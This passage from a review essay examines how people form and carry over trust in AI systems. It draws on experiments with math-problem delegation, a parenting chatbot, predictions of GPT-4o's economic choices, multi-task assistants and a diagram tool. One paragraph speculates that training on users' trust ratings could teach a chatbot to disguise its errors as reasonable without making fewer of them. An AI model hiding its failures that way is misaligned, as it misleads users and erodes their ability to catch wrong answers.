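| People for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for the easy problems only | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

This choice paid up to $2, or 10 cents per solved problem if the payment was proportional. In that case, participants who used AI for everything would earn only about 12 cents less than with the best choice, while those who used only people would earn 43 cents less.

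Dreyfuss and Raux expected a humanlike presentation to increase projection. For some participants, the AI system was called "Morgan", had a humanlike logo, and was described in the active voice. For the others, it was called a "black box" and was described in the passive voice, without any reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34% of participants chose AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. These shares correspond to about 20 and 9 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 35 percentage points.

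In an earlier sample of 309 people, participants also chose AI for everything less often with the black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux thought many of these participants had misjudged which problems people find hard. They had not preregistered this explanation, but they collected the new sample to test it. This time they told participants that the easy problems were at grade-school level and the hard ones at high-school level.

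Participants' behavior in training doesn't fit full projection, even for Morgan. They gave Morgan about 14 of the 30 easy problems and 22 or 23 of the hard ones. By the end, they expected it to solve 71% of the easy problems and 70% of the hard ones, so on average they had learned that difficulty hardly affected its results. They expected people to solve almost the same share of the easy problems, 72%. With the black box, participants expected the AI system to solve 61% of the easy problems and people to solve 69%.

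The black box may therefore have reduced full adoption partly by lowering people's overall opinion of the AI system. The effect stayed at about 20 percentage points when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for what participants expected before training. But they don't report adjusting for expectations at the end of training, which should matter more for the final choice.

The relationship between participants' expectations for easy and hard problems is more direct evidence of projection. In the earlier sample, participants who expected 10 points more of Morgan on easy problems at the end of training also expected 2.6 points more on hard ones. With the black box, the difference was 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is what one would expect if people credited Morgan, but not the black box, with a single general ability. But it doesn't show which part of the presentation mattered,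 because the two versions differed in name, logo and wording, and "black box" also suggests that the system is hard to understand. A third condition with a plain product name would have been useful.

### A chatbot for parents

For their field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, the economist Emily Oster's website about pregnancy and parenting. Dewey compares a parent's question with a list of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. ParentData's staff have checked these answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. In an interview in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux explained that chatbots interpret a question by its wording, which is only a proxy for its meaning. Two questions that mean the same to a person can therefore get different answers.

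Dreyfuss and Raux labelled about 2,200 real conversations and looked for pairs in which users asked the same question and received equally useless answers. When asked for the best car seat, Dewey advised one user on choosing a brand of baby food and another on where in the car to install the seat. When asked whether chicken salad is safe in pregnancy, it answered one user about chicken liver and another about salad greens.

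Parents and expectant parents rated how useful each answer was and estimated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way. The median estimate was 0.5% for the baby food answer and 13% for the one about where to install the car seat. It was 3% for chicken liver and 23% for salad greens. The final set had five pairs, and the two answers in each pair had the same median usefulness rating.

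The 905 participants in the main experiment were parents, were expecting a child, or were trying to have one. They all saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. About half saw the odder useless answer from each pair, and the rest saw the more reasonable one. The odder answers reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the more reasonable answers did, and their trust by 75% more.

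Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Among those new to the website, 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who saw the odder ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.4% of the first group and 0.9% of the second used it. The difference in use is therefore based on about 19 people, 15 of whom had seen the more reasonable errors.

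The answers in each pair may not have been equally useless. The more reasonable answer had a higher mean usefulness rating in all five pairs, by an average of 0.3 points on the five-point scale. None of these differences was statistically significant, but only about 26 people rated each answer. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for usefulness in their regressions, and a gap this small is unlikely to explain the whole effect on trust. Still, with only five pairs, it is hard to separate the effect of how reasonable an answer was from the effects of its other features.

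### Whether an odd error is a bad sign

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that an odd error by Dewey is no more informative about its quality than a reasonable one. Dewey always shows the answer with the highest matching score, so even an error that looks strange to a person was the closest match by Dewey's measure. A human adviser who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would be careless or confused, but Dewey can make that kind of error and still give mostly useful answers to other questions.

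This argument works for someone who already knows how good Dewey is. Other users have to judge how well its matching score reflects what people mean, and an odd error could be evidence that the score reflects it badly. Suppose a good chatbot gets 10% of questions wrong and a tenth of its errors are odd, while a poor one gets 30% wrong and half of its errors are odd. A user who starts out thinking the chatbot is equally likely to be good or poor should lower their belief that it is good to about 38% after a reasonable error, and to about 6% after an odd one. If odd errors made up the same share of both chatbots' errors, either kind of error should lower that belief to 25%.

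Users are therefore right to hold odd errors against a chatbot only if such errors make up a larger share of worse chatbots' errors. The experiment can't show whether this is true because it used only one chatbot. A study could test it by giving the same questions to several chatbots of different quality and comparing their errors.

Even if odd errors are a bad sign, more reasonable ones can do more harm. Anyone who asked about chicken salad would notice that an answer about chicken liver didn't address their question. But the answer about greens began by calling salad a healthy choice during pregnancy, and a hurried reader could take that as a yes for chicken salad.

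In the MIT IDE interview, Raux suggested that when people rate a chatbot's answers for training, developers could consider how much each kind of error damages users' trust, as well as the quality of the answers. That could prevent people from abandoning a good chatbot over a few strange mistakes. But it could also teach a chatbot to make its errors look reasonable without making fewer of them, so users would find wrong answers harder to notice.

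Most users know little about how an AI system works or whether their tasks resemble its training data, so it is natural for them to start by assuming that it will struggle with what people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this projection a bias. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned how the system performs on each task separately would avoid the errors of projection, but would need many more observations and might miss out on a useful system in the meantime. Which approach is better depends on how closely the system's performance follows human difficulty. Human difficulty would have been a reasonable first guide to Bard's performance, but it was almost useless for GPT-3.5.

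### Projecting human choices

Many decisions people could give to an AI system have no correct answer, such as how much money to risk or give away. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people also project human preferences onto AI. In January 2025, 300 participants made choices in nine economic problems. In one, they decided how many of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling the bet. In others, they decided how many tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average when acting for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close.

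In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose on average than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict choices similar to their own. He and colleagues call the tendency to expect typical human choices anthropomorphic projection, and the tendency to expect one's own choices self-projection. In their model, a person's prediction is

*ρ* · (own choice) + (1 − *ρ*) · (average human choice) + *r* · (AI choice − average human choice).

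Here *ρ* measures self-projection, and *r* is the share of the difference between AI and human choices that people foresee. Someone with correct expectations has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose that people give away 30 tokens on average, an AI system gives 50, and a stingy user would give 10. If *ρ* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.25, the user predicts that the system will give 5 + 15 + 5 = 25 tokens, half of what it gives.

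Both kinds of projection can lead people to delegate too much, and an improvement in the AI system can then make them worse off. Suppose the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from what the user wants, the user's own rough guess has an expected loss of 1, and the user expects the system to be off by half as much as it really is. If the system is off by 2.1, the user expects it to be off by 1.05, for a loss of 1.10, and so makes the choice alone. If a better version is off by 1.9, the user expects a loss of 0.90 and delegates, but the actual loss is 3.61. Someone with correct expectations would make the choice alone in both cases, and He and colleagues show that an improvement in the system can't make such a person worse off.

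GPT-4o is no longer a current model, and it had to choose without reasoning first, so newer systems might choose more as people expect. He and colleagues think that self-projection is more likely to last. If people with different preferences each expect the same system to choose as they would, most of them must be wrong, however good the system is. A system could reduce these errors only for the user preferences it knew about.

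In a September 2025 follow-up, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead of GPT-4o's, and projected their own choices onto them to a similar degree. Their predictions were still much more accurate than those about GPT-4o.

In the main experiment, participants with more experience of generative AI did not predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately, although Rambachan had suggested that people might get better at predicting language models with practice. He and colleagues also found no evidence that these participants' self-projection differed substantially from that of others. But people who use a chatbot in ordinary ways rarely see how it would bet or give away their money, so their experience may have taught them little about these choices.

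## One assistant used for three tasks

People who use a chatbot every day learn how well it handles their usual requests, but their next request may be of a different kind. A student who has received good grammar corrections from an assistant may then ask it for a travel plan. For *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Shreyan Biswas, Alexander Erlei and Ujwal Gadiraju had people work through three different tasks with one assistant and asked them after every question how accurate they thought the assistant was.

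### Thirty questions each

The 240 participants, all adults in the United States, each worked through ten questions per task, or 7,200 in total across participants. In the grammar task they judged whether a sentence was correct. In the travel task they planned a one-day trip from the information provided, and in the visual task they answered everyday questions about pictures. Biswas and colleagues simulated the assistant, scripting its answers to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the visual ones. Its grammar accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. The three accuracy levels roughly follow the order of difficulty in published benchmark results, but they don't describe any real model.

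Each participant did the tasks in one of six orders, assigned at random. On every question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. Whatever they chose, they then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time. Seeing both answers every time made learning much easier than it is in ordinary use.

### What carried over

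Participants whose belief in the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief about 3 points higher, or about 4 points higher in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people form an overall impression of an assistant and carry it into new tasks.

Some of this relationship probably arises because some people expect more of AI than others do, whatever the task. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started each task with a belief about 8 points higher. People with high expectations tend to finish one task with a high belief and start the next with a high belief, even if the first task taught them nothing about the second. The main analysis only partly accounts for these differences between people. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the 3 points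 shrank to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

That comparison probably errs in the other direction and understates the real carry-over. It tests whether people's starting beliefs rose from the second task to the third if their final beliefs had risen from the first task to the second. Someone who happened to start the second task with an unusually high estimate would probably also finish it with a high one. Their final beliefs would then tend to rise from the first task to the second, while their starting beliefs would tend to fall from the second to the third.

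Because the tasks came in random order, chance decided how accurate the assistant had been in a participant's previous task. This allows a cleaner test of whether experience with one task affects expectations about the next. The effect was small, with the starting belief in the next task 0.09 points higher for each additional point of accuracy in the previous one. Participants who came to travel planning from the visual questions, where the assistant was right 90% of the time, would thus expect its accuracy to be about 5 points higher than would those who came from grammar, where it was right 30% of the time.

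These analyses treat rises and falls in belief alike, so they can't show whether a bad first task lowered expectations more than a good one raised them, as the pitchfork effect in preschoolers would suggest.

### Half the Bayesian rate

Biswas and colleagues also compared each change of belief within a task with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Their benchmark, the Beta-Binomial model, treats a belief as if it came from a number of earlier answers. If someone's belief *b* is worth *n* imagined answers, their belief after one real answer should be

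(*n* · *b* + *f*) / (*n* + 1),

where *f* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The larger *n* is, the less a single answer should change the belief.

To estimate *n*, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70% and expects to rise to 75% after a right answer has an *n* of 5, because 3.5 right answers out of 5 become 4.5 out of 6. If the answer is then wrong, their belief should fall to 3.5 out of 6, or 58%. On average, participants' beliefs changed only 52% as much as the benchmark required, so this person's belief would fall to about 64%.

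The difference adds up over a task. After ten grammar questions with three right answers, this person should believe that the assistant is right 43% of the time. If each update were about half as large as it should be, they would still put it at 56%, when the true figure is 30%. Slow updating therefore gives more weight to people's starting beliefs, including any they carried over from another task.

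Psychologists have long found that people change their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, and call this conservatism. But the exact rate in this experiment is uncertain, because small changes in the answers to the hypothetical questions change *n* a lot. If the person in the example had said 80% instead of 75%, *n* would be 2, and a wrong answer should lower their belief by 23 points instead of 12. People who answer in round numbers can easily be off by 5 points, and random errors in the benchmark make people seem to update more slowly than they do. The 52% is also based on only 3,430 updates, because many participants gave hypothetical answers that failed the researchers' quality checks. With less strict checks, the rate was 47% to 49%.

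### When people let the assistant answer

Participants delegated more when they thought the assistant was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. A 10-point increase in believed accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The odds are the chance that someone delegates divided by the chance that they don't. The two effects are similar in size, as we would expect if people compare the assistant's chance of being right with their own.

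However, participants often did not choose the option they thought more likely to be right. Someone who gives the assistant a 50% chance of being right and themselves an 80% chance should never delegate, and should always delegate if the two numbers are swapped. Yet swapping them would make the odds of delegating only about 2.8 times as high. For the same belief about the assistant, the odds of delegating were also about three times as high for visual questions as for grammar. This comparison did not account for self-confidence, so participants may have been surer of their grammar.

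People may also keep using AI because they have just been using it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to do two simple tasks with a chatbot or alone, then let them choose whether to use it for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also more inclined to believe that it saved time, although in another of the researchers' studies people took about 10 seconds longer on easy tasks with the chatbot than without it. A habit or a mistaken belief about speed can therefore carry over from one task to the next, as can a belief about accuracy.

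### Whether a rational user would start afresh

Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over of trust between tasks irrational. They argue that because an assistant's accuracy can vary from task to task, a rational user would start each new task afresh. This follows only if accuracy on one task is no evidence about accuracy on another.

If accuracies on two tasks A and B correlate at *r* across the assistants someone might be using, and are equally spread out on both, the best linear prediction is

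expected accuracy on B = average on B + *r* · (accuracy on A − average on A).

For example, suppose the average assistant gets 60% on task A and 50% on task B, and *r* is 0.5. If your assistant gets 80% on A, it is 20 points better than average, and half of that difference carries over, so you would expect 60% on B. Someone who ignored the result on A would expect 50%, which would be correct only if *r* were zero. Someone who assumed the assistant was equally good at everything would expect 80%.

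A carry-over of 3 to 4 points in 10 would thus be right if *r* were 0.3 to 0.4. Ten answers are a small sample, so the smaller figure from the random task order must be corrected for chance before it can be compared with *r*. If assistants' true accuracies typically differ from the average by 20 points, and estimates from ten answers are typically off by 15 points, users should treat only about 60% of any observed difference from the average as real. If *r* were 0.5, they should then carry over about 0.3 points for each point of observed accuracy. Participants carried over 0.09 points, which would be right if *r* were about 0.14.

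In the experiment, participants who generalized from one task to the others adjusted their expectations in the wrong direction. The assistant's three accuracies averaged 60%, so after a task at 90% the other two averaged 45%, and after a task at 30% they averaged 75%. Participants had no way of knowing this, so whether they were right to generalize depends on how real assistants' abilities are related.

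### How closely models' scores are correlated

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, just as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) found a mean correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks, using 96 configurations of recent models, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate professional work or tasks with several steps. A model's average score on the 11 benchmarks other than the one in question predicted 77% of the variance in its scores on these four.

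Such figures would justify a large carry-over, but they come from models of different ages. Newer models are better at almost everything, so comparing old and new models produces high correlations even between abilities that have little else in common. Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Two models that far apart would rank in the same order on nearly any test. Someone who already knows that their assistant is a current model needs the *r* among models of about the same age.

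That correlation is lower, but probably not zero. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared 19 models on five benchmarks and found that removing the effect of release date lowered the mean correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Among the four newest models it could compare, on four benchmarks, the mean was 0.43, but four models are too few for a reliable estimate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists averages of 0.56 and 0.73 from two earlier studies. In its own data, according to Zhu, removing the effect of model size lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.48.

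If *r* is between 0.4 and 0.7, a rational user of a real assistant should not start afresh. The participants' carry-over of 3 to 4 points in 10 would be slightly too small, and the effect of the assistant's actual accuracy on their later beliefs much too small.

The tasks people bring to an assistant may have a lower *r*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models, and suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Proofreading and planning a trip may have less in common than two benchmarks do.

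The other reason is that the cause of the correlations is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. One underlying ability may make a model better at everything, or developers may work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for separate abilities in the Claude models of 2024 and 2025, which were better at tasks with many steps, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their overall level would suggest. If developers improve each ability separately, a good benchmark record is little help in predicting how a model will do on an unusual task that no developer has worked on.

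Krakauer also argues that, apart from their general ability, models have become specialized. When he removed the general component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. But the method would produce an average of −0.25 even if models' particular strengths were unrelated. Subtracting the average of five scores from each score leaves remainders that must add up to zero, so one can be high only if others are low. Some individual correlations are more informative, such as the −0.80 between school mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions, though it is based on only 19 models.

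### Why good models can share a weakness

Even a perfect correlation between two tasks doesn't mean that a model is equally good at both. The table shows three imagined assistants.

| Imagined assistant | Grammar | Travel planning | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Strongest | 30% | 60% | 90% |

The correlation between any two of these tasks is 1, because the strongest assistant is best at all three and the weakest is worst at all three. Yet all the assistants are bad at grammar, averaging 20% compared with 80% on visual questions. Someone who sees the strongest assistant get 90% of the visual questions right can predict its grammar score exactly only if they know these averages. Otherwise, they might expect it to score 90% on grammar too, which is 60 points too high.

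Correlations between benchmarks show how models compare with one another, but a user wants to know how well one model does on different tasks. People have a good idea from experience of how well human helpers do each task on average. With AI systems, they may instead judge by what is hard for people, as Dreyfuss and Raux found with school mathematics. Biswas and colleagues propose that assistants show their reliability for each kind of task. They didn't test this, but it would give users information that an overall impression lacks.

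Benchmark scores also don't show which questions a model gets wrong, so a user who could predict its score perfectly would still not know which answers to check.

### Household robots and self-driving cars

A single value of *r* can't be right for every pair of tasks. Someone who has watched a robot pick up a bottle should expect it to be better at picking up a can than at crossing a crowded room. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make this distinction. In the household experiment, half of the tasks involved picking up and placing objects, and half involved moving around a room. In a separate driving experiment, a simulated car parked or dealt with traffic.

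Each of the 32 participants first sorted the tasks into easier and harder ones. Before and after watching the machine succeed twice or fail twice at tasks of one kind, they rated their trust in it for three other tasks on a seven-point scale. Their trust changed more for tasks of the same kind, but it also changed for tasks of the other kind. After the household demonstrations, participants' trust in the robot for a new task differed from their trust in it for the task they had seen by 0.28 points when the new task was of the same kind and by 1.78 points when it was of the other kind.

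Task difficulty also affected how trust carried over. Participants who saw the car succeed at a hard task trusted it almost as much with easier ones, but those who saw it succeed at an easy task were more doubtful about harder ones. There was weak evidence that distrust after a failure extended more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones.

Soh and colleagues built a mathematical model of a rational observer who generalizes in this way. It places each task at a point in a space, so that similar tasks are close together. The strength of the carry-over between two tasks is

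exp(−*d*²),

where *d* is the distance between them, measured so that some differences between tasks count more than others. This number plays the part of *r*. It is 1 for identical tasks, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. A rational user would therefore start almost afresh on a very different task, but not on a similar one. This model and two others that allow trust to vary by task predicted participants' trust in new tasks better than earlier models that treat trust as a single number.

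The model describes how people generalize, and they are right to do so when the tasks that seem similar to them are also similar for the machine. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because it was shaped like the soda bottle the robot had already picked up. Shape is a sensible thing to consider for a robot's gripper, but the similarity that matters for a language model is harder to see. The experiments can't show whether participants' judgments were accurate, because the researchers programmed every success and failure in advance.

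### Distrust of other systems

People also generalize from one AI system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Benjamin Richardson and colleagues in which participants worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, participants became less willing to use unrelated ones. In a 2025 study by Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues, participants who had seen one AI system behave harmfully extended their distrust to all AI systems. Participants who had seen a person behave the same way extended their distrust to other people less strongly.

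Ordinary mistakes can have a similar effect. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people generalized more broadly from an AI system's error to other AI systems than they did from a comparable human error. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

That belief is a reason to expect the same system to repeat its error, but it doesn't show that a different system will make it. A better reason to expect the error from another system is that different developers' models tend to share weaknesses, as they did with the spelling puzzles. If one model fails such a puzzle, it makes sense to doubt another model's answer to it, but much less sense to stop using a weather forecast.

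## An experiment that found no extra penalty for easy errors

If people judge an AI system as they would judge a person, its errors on easy tasks should damage their trust more than its errors on hard ones. Several experiments have found this, but a larger one from 2026 did not.

### Missed targets and mislabelled jackets

In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson reported two experiments in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. In one, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. In the other, it made errors only on difficult trials for some participants and on both kinds for others, and the errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, participants whose aid had made errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than those whose aid had made errors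 only on difficult ones. They also became more willing to report a target and did worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

*Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to errors by automated agents, attributes such results to how noticeable the errors are. When people can easily do a task themselves, a machine's mistake stands out. People may therefore notice more of the easy errors, or judge the machine more harshly for each one they notice.

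An experiment in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) helps to separate these two explanations. Participants read 30 sentences that shoppers had written about a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy. Each sentence was labelled "laptop" or "jacket", and participants said whether the label was correct. The researchers had already asked 54 other people to sort the sentences. All of them recognised that a request for pockets and a hood described a jacket, but only about half correctly sorted a sentence such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

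Three groups of 45 people saw the same 30 labelled sentences, of which ten were easy, ten difficult and ten impossible. Eight labels were wrong, all on easy sentences for the first group, difficult ones for the second and impossible ones for the third. The labels were therefore 73% accurate for every group, but the groups' average estimates of accuracy were 66%, 73% and 78% respectively. The table converts these averages into numbers of labels.

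| Where the eight wrong labels were | Labels participants rejected | Wrong labels they estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 11 | 10 |
| Difficult sentences | 6 | 8 |
| Impossible sentences | 4 | 7 |

Nobody told participants which labels were wrong, and some said they accepted a label when in doubt. On the impossible sentences, the third group accepted 67% of the labels, although only two of the ten were right. If people gave extra weight to each easy error they noticed, the first group should have estimated more errors than the number of labels it rejected, but it estimated slightly fewer. The other two groups estimated more. The differences between the groups therefore seem to come mostly from how many errors people noticed.

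Participants' doubts about correct labels also lowered their estimates. Two further groups saw only correct labels, but estimated 95% accuracy when all 30 sentences were easy and 82% when the sentences were mixed. Papenmeier and colleagues did not tell participants who or what had chosen the labels, so some may not have thought they were judging a machine.

### Ten diagrams and a bid

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the errors were plain to everyone. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of connected boxes, like those in project plans. For each diagram, they saw a sketch and a prompt written for the tool, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw what it drew. They earned 10 cents for each correct guess. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row,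 and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or some other complication.

Participants were in six groups of about 96 people. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants saw the diagrams in order of increasing or decreasing complexity, which made the pattern easier to spot. At the end they saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

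Using both orders was a sensible precaution, because the timing of an error can affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a classifier that made at most one false alarm in 14 images. Participants' trust depended on the classifier's accuracy, when the false alarm came, and how serious it was.

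The diagram tool's users then got eight new diagrams and had to write the prompts themselves. They received $0.50 for each diagram the tool drew correctly. To use the tool, they had to bid under a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. A computer draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays the price, which may be less than the bid, and uses the tool. Otherwise, the participant pays nothing and can't use it.

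This procedure rewards honest bids. Suppose using the tool is worth 27 cents to someone. If they bid 35 cents and the price is 30, they pay 3 cents more than the tool is worth. If they bid 20 cents and the price is 25, they miss a gain of 2 cents. A bid of exactly 27 cents avoids both mistakes, and since the bid doesn't affect the price, bidding low can't save them money.

For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about average winnings, using the tool is worth $0.50 times the chance of success. A risk-neutral person who bids $0.27 therefore believes that chance is 0.27 / 0.50, or 54%. This is the chance that the tool will succeed with that person's own prompt, so someone who thinks the tool is excellent but doubts their skill at writing prompts will bid low. People may also bid less because they dislike risk or don't want to write a prompt.

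### What lowered the bids

Participants bid less when they had seen more errors.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

The implied chance fell by only 12 percentage points when the tool's success rate in the demonstrations fell by 40, from 90% to 50%. Participants' doubts about their own prompts can't fully explain such a small drop. Someone who took the demonstrated rate at face value and expected their prompts to work 60% of the time with a perfect tool should lower their estimate from 54% to 30%. Participants probably gave considerable weight to their existing views of AI, which is reasonable after only ten demonstrations.

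Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made little difference. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones. Before rounding, the gap was closer to 1 cent than to 2, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the expected direction about 16% of the time. Anthis and colleagues had predicted that the gap would grow with the number of errors, but it didn't.

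The researchers had also predicted that a given number of errors on simple diagrams would lower bids at least as much as two more than that number on complex ones. They counted this as confirmed if bids after the easy errors were less than 5 cents higher than bids after the hard ones. The comparison of three easy errors with five hard ones passed this test, and the comparison of one with three narrowly failed. But passing is not evidence of an extra penalty for easy errors. Two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the groups would probably have been within 5 cents of each other even if difficulty had no effect.

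Two other results did show a difference. Before and after the experiment, participants rated statements about AI in general, such as that it makes them more productive. Errors on simple diagrams lowered these ratings by 0.09 points more than errors on complex ones. This difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.036), but would not be in a test that allowed for an effect in either direction (*p* ≈ 0.07).

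The other difference was among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. In the groups that saw five errors, these participants bid less if the errors had been on simple diagrams. After five errors on simple diagrams, they also bid 9 cents less than people who follow AI more closely. The researchers corrected for the many comparisons they explored, but the reported standard errors are surprisingly small. They are 1 to 2 cents, about the same as in the main comparison, which used all 577 participants. A comparison within groups of about 96 people should be much less precise. The researchers may have treated each person's eight bids as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

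### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues explain the main result by distinguishing alignment from clarity, both of which affect how people react to a jagged frontier. Alignment is how closely a system's successes and failures match what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the system can and can't do. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve, because a user whose expectations are right needs only a few examples. But users can also achieve clarity through long experience, or because the pattern of errors is easy to see.

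A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. No person has that mix of abilities, yet people expect it of calculators and rely on them without hesitation. A system can therefore be very unlike a person and still have both alignment and clarity.

In the diagram experiment, errors on simple diagrams matched people's expectations less well than errors on complex ones, but both patterns were about equally easy to see. Bids were similar, which is what should happen if the clarity of a pattern matters more than how well it matches expectations. The results with the simulated assistant Marvin also fit this account. Its errors on blue squares had nothing to do with what people find difficult, but workers could learn the rule and profit from it until an update changed it.

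Anthis and colleagues arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and they assumed that the two patterns were equally clear. A third of participants saw only one error, which is hardly enough to show a pattern. Average bids are also a poor measure of how clear a pattern was. Someone who has learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those than for complex ones, and someone who has learned the opposite pattern should do the reverse. Two of the eight new diagrams were easier, four were of medium difficulty and two were harder, so both people could have the same average bid. A better test of what participants had learned would be whether their bids for simple and complex diagrams differed in the right direction.

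The researchers propose an experiment that varies clarity directly. Errors could depend on something users easily overlook, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or could occur at random. The researchers expect a lack of clarity to reduce reliance more than errors on simple diagrams do.

### Why earlier studies found a penalty

The summary of errors probably explains much of the conflict with Papenmeier and colleagues' results. Their participants had to find the errors themselves and missed many of the hard ones, while the diagram tool's users learned how often it had failed. If easy errors do more damage mainly because people notice more of them, the extra damage should disappear when people notice every error.

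Madhavan's participants could also trust their own eyes instead of the aid, an alternative that the diagram tool's users lacked. An aid that misses an obvious target gives people a reason to prefer their own judgment. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects on how much they then rely on the aid for difficult trials. People tend to rely on an aid more when a task seems hard, even if they would do better alone, but less when its errors are obvious. In the diagram experiment, participants could only pay for the tool or give up the chance of a reward, so thinking they were better than it at the task was no reason to bid less.

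People in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment were told whether ChatGPT had solved the problem, so differences in noticing errors can't explain why they lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy one. But they saw only one result, while the diagram tool's users saw ten. In Rasch's model, seeing the other results too removes the effect. In the earlier example of a strong and a weak stranger, the strong one has a 5% chance of failing the easy task and a 50% chance of solving the hard one, while the weak one's chances are 50% and 5%. Each therefore has a 2.5% chance of failing the easy task and solving the hard one, so seeing both results gives no evidence about whether the stranger is strong or weak. The same is true of solving the easy task and failing the hard one.

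More generally, when everyone attempts the same tasks, Rasch's model estimates ability only from the number of right answers. Someone who estimated the diagram tool's ability in the same way as a person's might find failures on the simplest diagrams odd, but would still bid the same as after failures on the most complex ones. The similar bids are therefore compatible with human projection. The researchers could test for this projection by showing each participant a single failure.

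The range of difficulty was also narrow. Most adults could draw even the most complex diagram in the demonstrations by hand, whereas Papenmeier's sentences ranged from ones that everyone classified correctly to ones that people could only guess at. In the groups that saw five errors, the hardest "simple" diagram was five boxes in a row, and the easiest "complex" one was five boxes with a complication. Some participants may have considered all the tool's errors easy ones.

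Bids may also not reflect effects that show up in what people say. Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to make the tool seem less predictable, and cautious people to bid less as a result. But someone who thinks the tool is equally likely to work 30% or 70% of the time has the same chance of winning the next reward as someone who is sure it works 50% of the time. Only people who dislike not knowing the odds would bid less. Still, the difference between bids and stated beliefs can't explain the conflict with Madhavan's experiments, because easy errors changed what people did in those experiments.

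Another possible explanation is that people have become more familiar with AI. Those who have often heard that chatbots fail at simple things may no longer be surprised when one does. The lower bids of participants who rarely follow AI would support this explanation if they appeared again in a new sample, but these participants may also differ from others in many other ways.

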